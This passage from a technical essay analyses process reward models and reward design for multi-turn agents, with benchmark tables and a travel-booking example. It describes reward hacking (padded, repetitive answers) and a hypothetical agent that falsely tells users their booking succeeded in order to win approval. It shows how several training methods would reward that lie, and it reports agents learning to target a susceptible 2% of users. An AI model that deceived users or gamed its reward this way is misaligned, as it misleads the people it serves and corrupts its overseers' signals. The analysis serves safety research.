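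To score steps well, the PRM needed training labels for the first mistake as well as for how each attempt ended. The researchers used it to choose the best of several solutions to problems from MATH500. Without labels for the first mistake, accuracy fell from 47.0% with 8 solutions to 38.2% with 128, because a wider choice gave the PRM more chances to pick a wrong solution that it had overrated. With all the labels, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6%.

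Zhang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with different rewards. The table averages its accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% |
| PURE's worst-step rule, no answer checks | 42.2% |
| Answer checks only | 43.7% |
| Conditional reward model, no answer checks | 48.5% |
| Conditional reward model plus answer checks | 49.7% |

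With the ordinary PRM, the reward rose while the model wrote long, repetitive answers and its accuracy fell. This did not happen with the conditional reward model. The conditional model's lead over answer checks depends partly on AIME 2024, a set of only 30 problems, where the model trained with it solved 13 and the model trained on answer checks solved 9.

No step can earn more than zero, so padding cannot raise the total. A very short reply might still score well if the PRM detects no mistake in it, as happened with other error-detecting scorers. Zhang and colleagues derive their rewards from the shaping theorem, using $\log P$ as the potential, but they do not set the potential to zero at the end. The policy is therefore trained to maximise the PRM's estimate of success, and the theorem does not protect against errors in that estimate.

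### When the outcome label is a satisfied user

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards as the most resistant to hacking because they rely on verified answers. Users' satisfaction at the end of a task lacks this protection because it does not verify the result.

Suppose the travel company cannot see booking records and counts a conversation as a success if the user sounds satisfied at the end. Attempt D, the false report that pleases the user, would then count as a success. ReNorm gives D a total of −0.2 when success is checked against the booking records. When success is judged by satisfaction, each turn's reward rises by 1 and the total becomes 2.8, compared with 2.0 for the honest booking in A. Even if the step scorer graded the lie 0, that turn's reward would not be negative, because ReNorm never penalises a step in an attempt that counts as successful.

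The other designs pass on the same error in different ways.

| Method | What it assumes about the outcome signal | What happens if D counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGate | A reliable check on several attempts at one task | Training rewards every turn of D and ignores the PRM |
| ReNorm | A reliable check on every attempt | Every turn of D gains one point |
| iStar | A reliable ranking of attempts | The PRM learns to favour the false report |
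| Conditional reward model | Reliable labels when the PRM is trained | The PRM learns that the false report is not a mistake |

The effect can be large. If only D pleases its user out of eight attempts, and the other seven honestly report that the booking failed, GRPO gives every turn of D an advantage of about 2.6 and every turn of the honest attempts about −0.4. Under VeriGate, one deceived user is enough to switch off a PRM that might have detected the lie. With the conditional reward model, the error stays in the PRM after the company stops collecting satisfaction labels.

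In SOTOPIA, the outcome is a rating of whether the agent got what it wanted from a conversation, which an agent could sometimes do by misleading the other party. iStar's higher ratings therefore don't show that its agents behaved honestly.

### Approval as a constraint

When a developer adds approval to success with a fixed weight, as Meta did with hearts and helpfulness, enough approval can make up for worse work. An alternative is to improve approval only while the success rate stays above a floor $c$:

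$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[a(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[S(\tau)] \ge c.$$

Here $a(\tau)$ is the average approval per turn in attempt $\tau$. Using the average matters because, with a sum, the agent could meet the floor and still chat for five turns before each booking.

A standard way to solve such a problem is to train on $a(\tau) + \mu S(\tau)$ and adjust $\mu$ during training. The program raises $\mu$ when the success rate is below the floor and lowers it when the rate is above, but never below zero. At any moment this is still a weighted sum, but unlike a fixed weight, $\mu$ keeps rising if the agent stops making bookings, until bookings earn the higher score again. In the example, A averages 0.5 and succeeds, while D averages 0.9 and fails. D scores higher as long as $\mu$ is below 0.4, so the success rate falls and $\mu$ rises until A scores higher.

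The floor also lets the agent fail some users. If A and D are the only options and the floor is 90%, the policy that meets the floor with the highest approval is to book honestly for 90% of users and deceive the other 10%, which raises average approval from 0.50 to 0.54. The agent could also concentrate its failures on particular people. The agents trained by Williams and colleagues learned to pick out a susceptible 2% of users, and a 95% floor would let an agent fail all of them. The company could set separate floors for different groups, but only for groups it had thought to define.

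A stricter rule applies to each attempt separately and pays for approval only if the task succeeded:

$$R(\tau) = S(\tau)\,\big(1 + \lambda\, a(\tau)\big).$$

A then earns $1 + 0.5\lambda$ and D earns nothing, however large $\lambda$ is. But the reward becomes sparse again, because an agent that fails all eight attempts at a task gets eight zeros.

None of the four designs maximises approval while setting a floor on success, so their results don't show whether training a multi-turn agent this way would be stable. Sampling error alone could make it unstable. With 100 attempts and a true success rate of 90%, the measured rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so $\mu$ would often change by chance.

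Where nobody can check success, a developer might require a minimum helpfulness score instead, but how well this works would depend heavily on where the minimum is set. A minimum 5% below the score of Meta's version trained without hearts as a reward would still have allowed the milder of the two versions trained with them, despite its habit of saying "bye".
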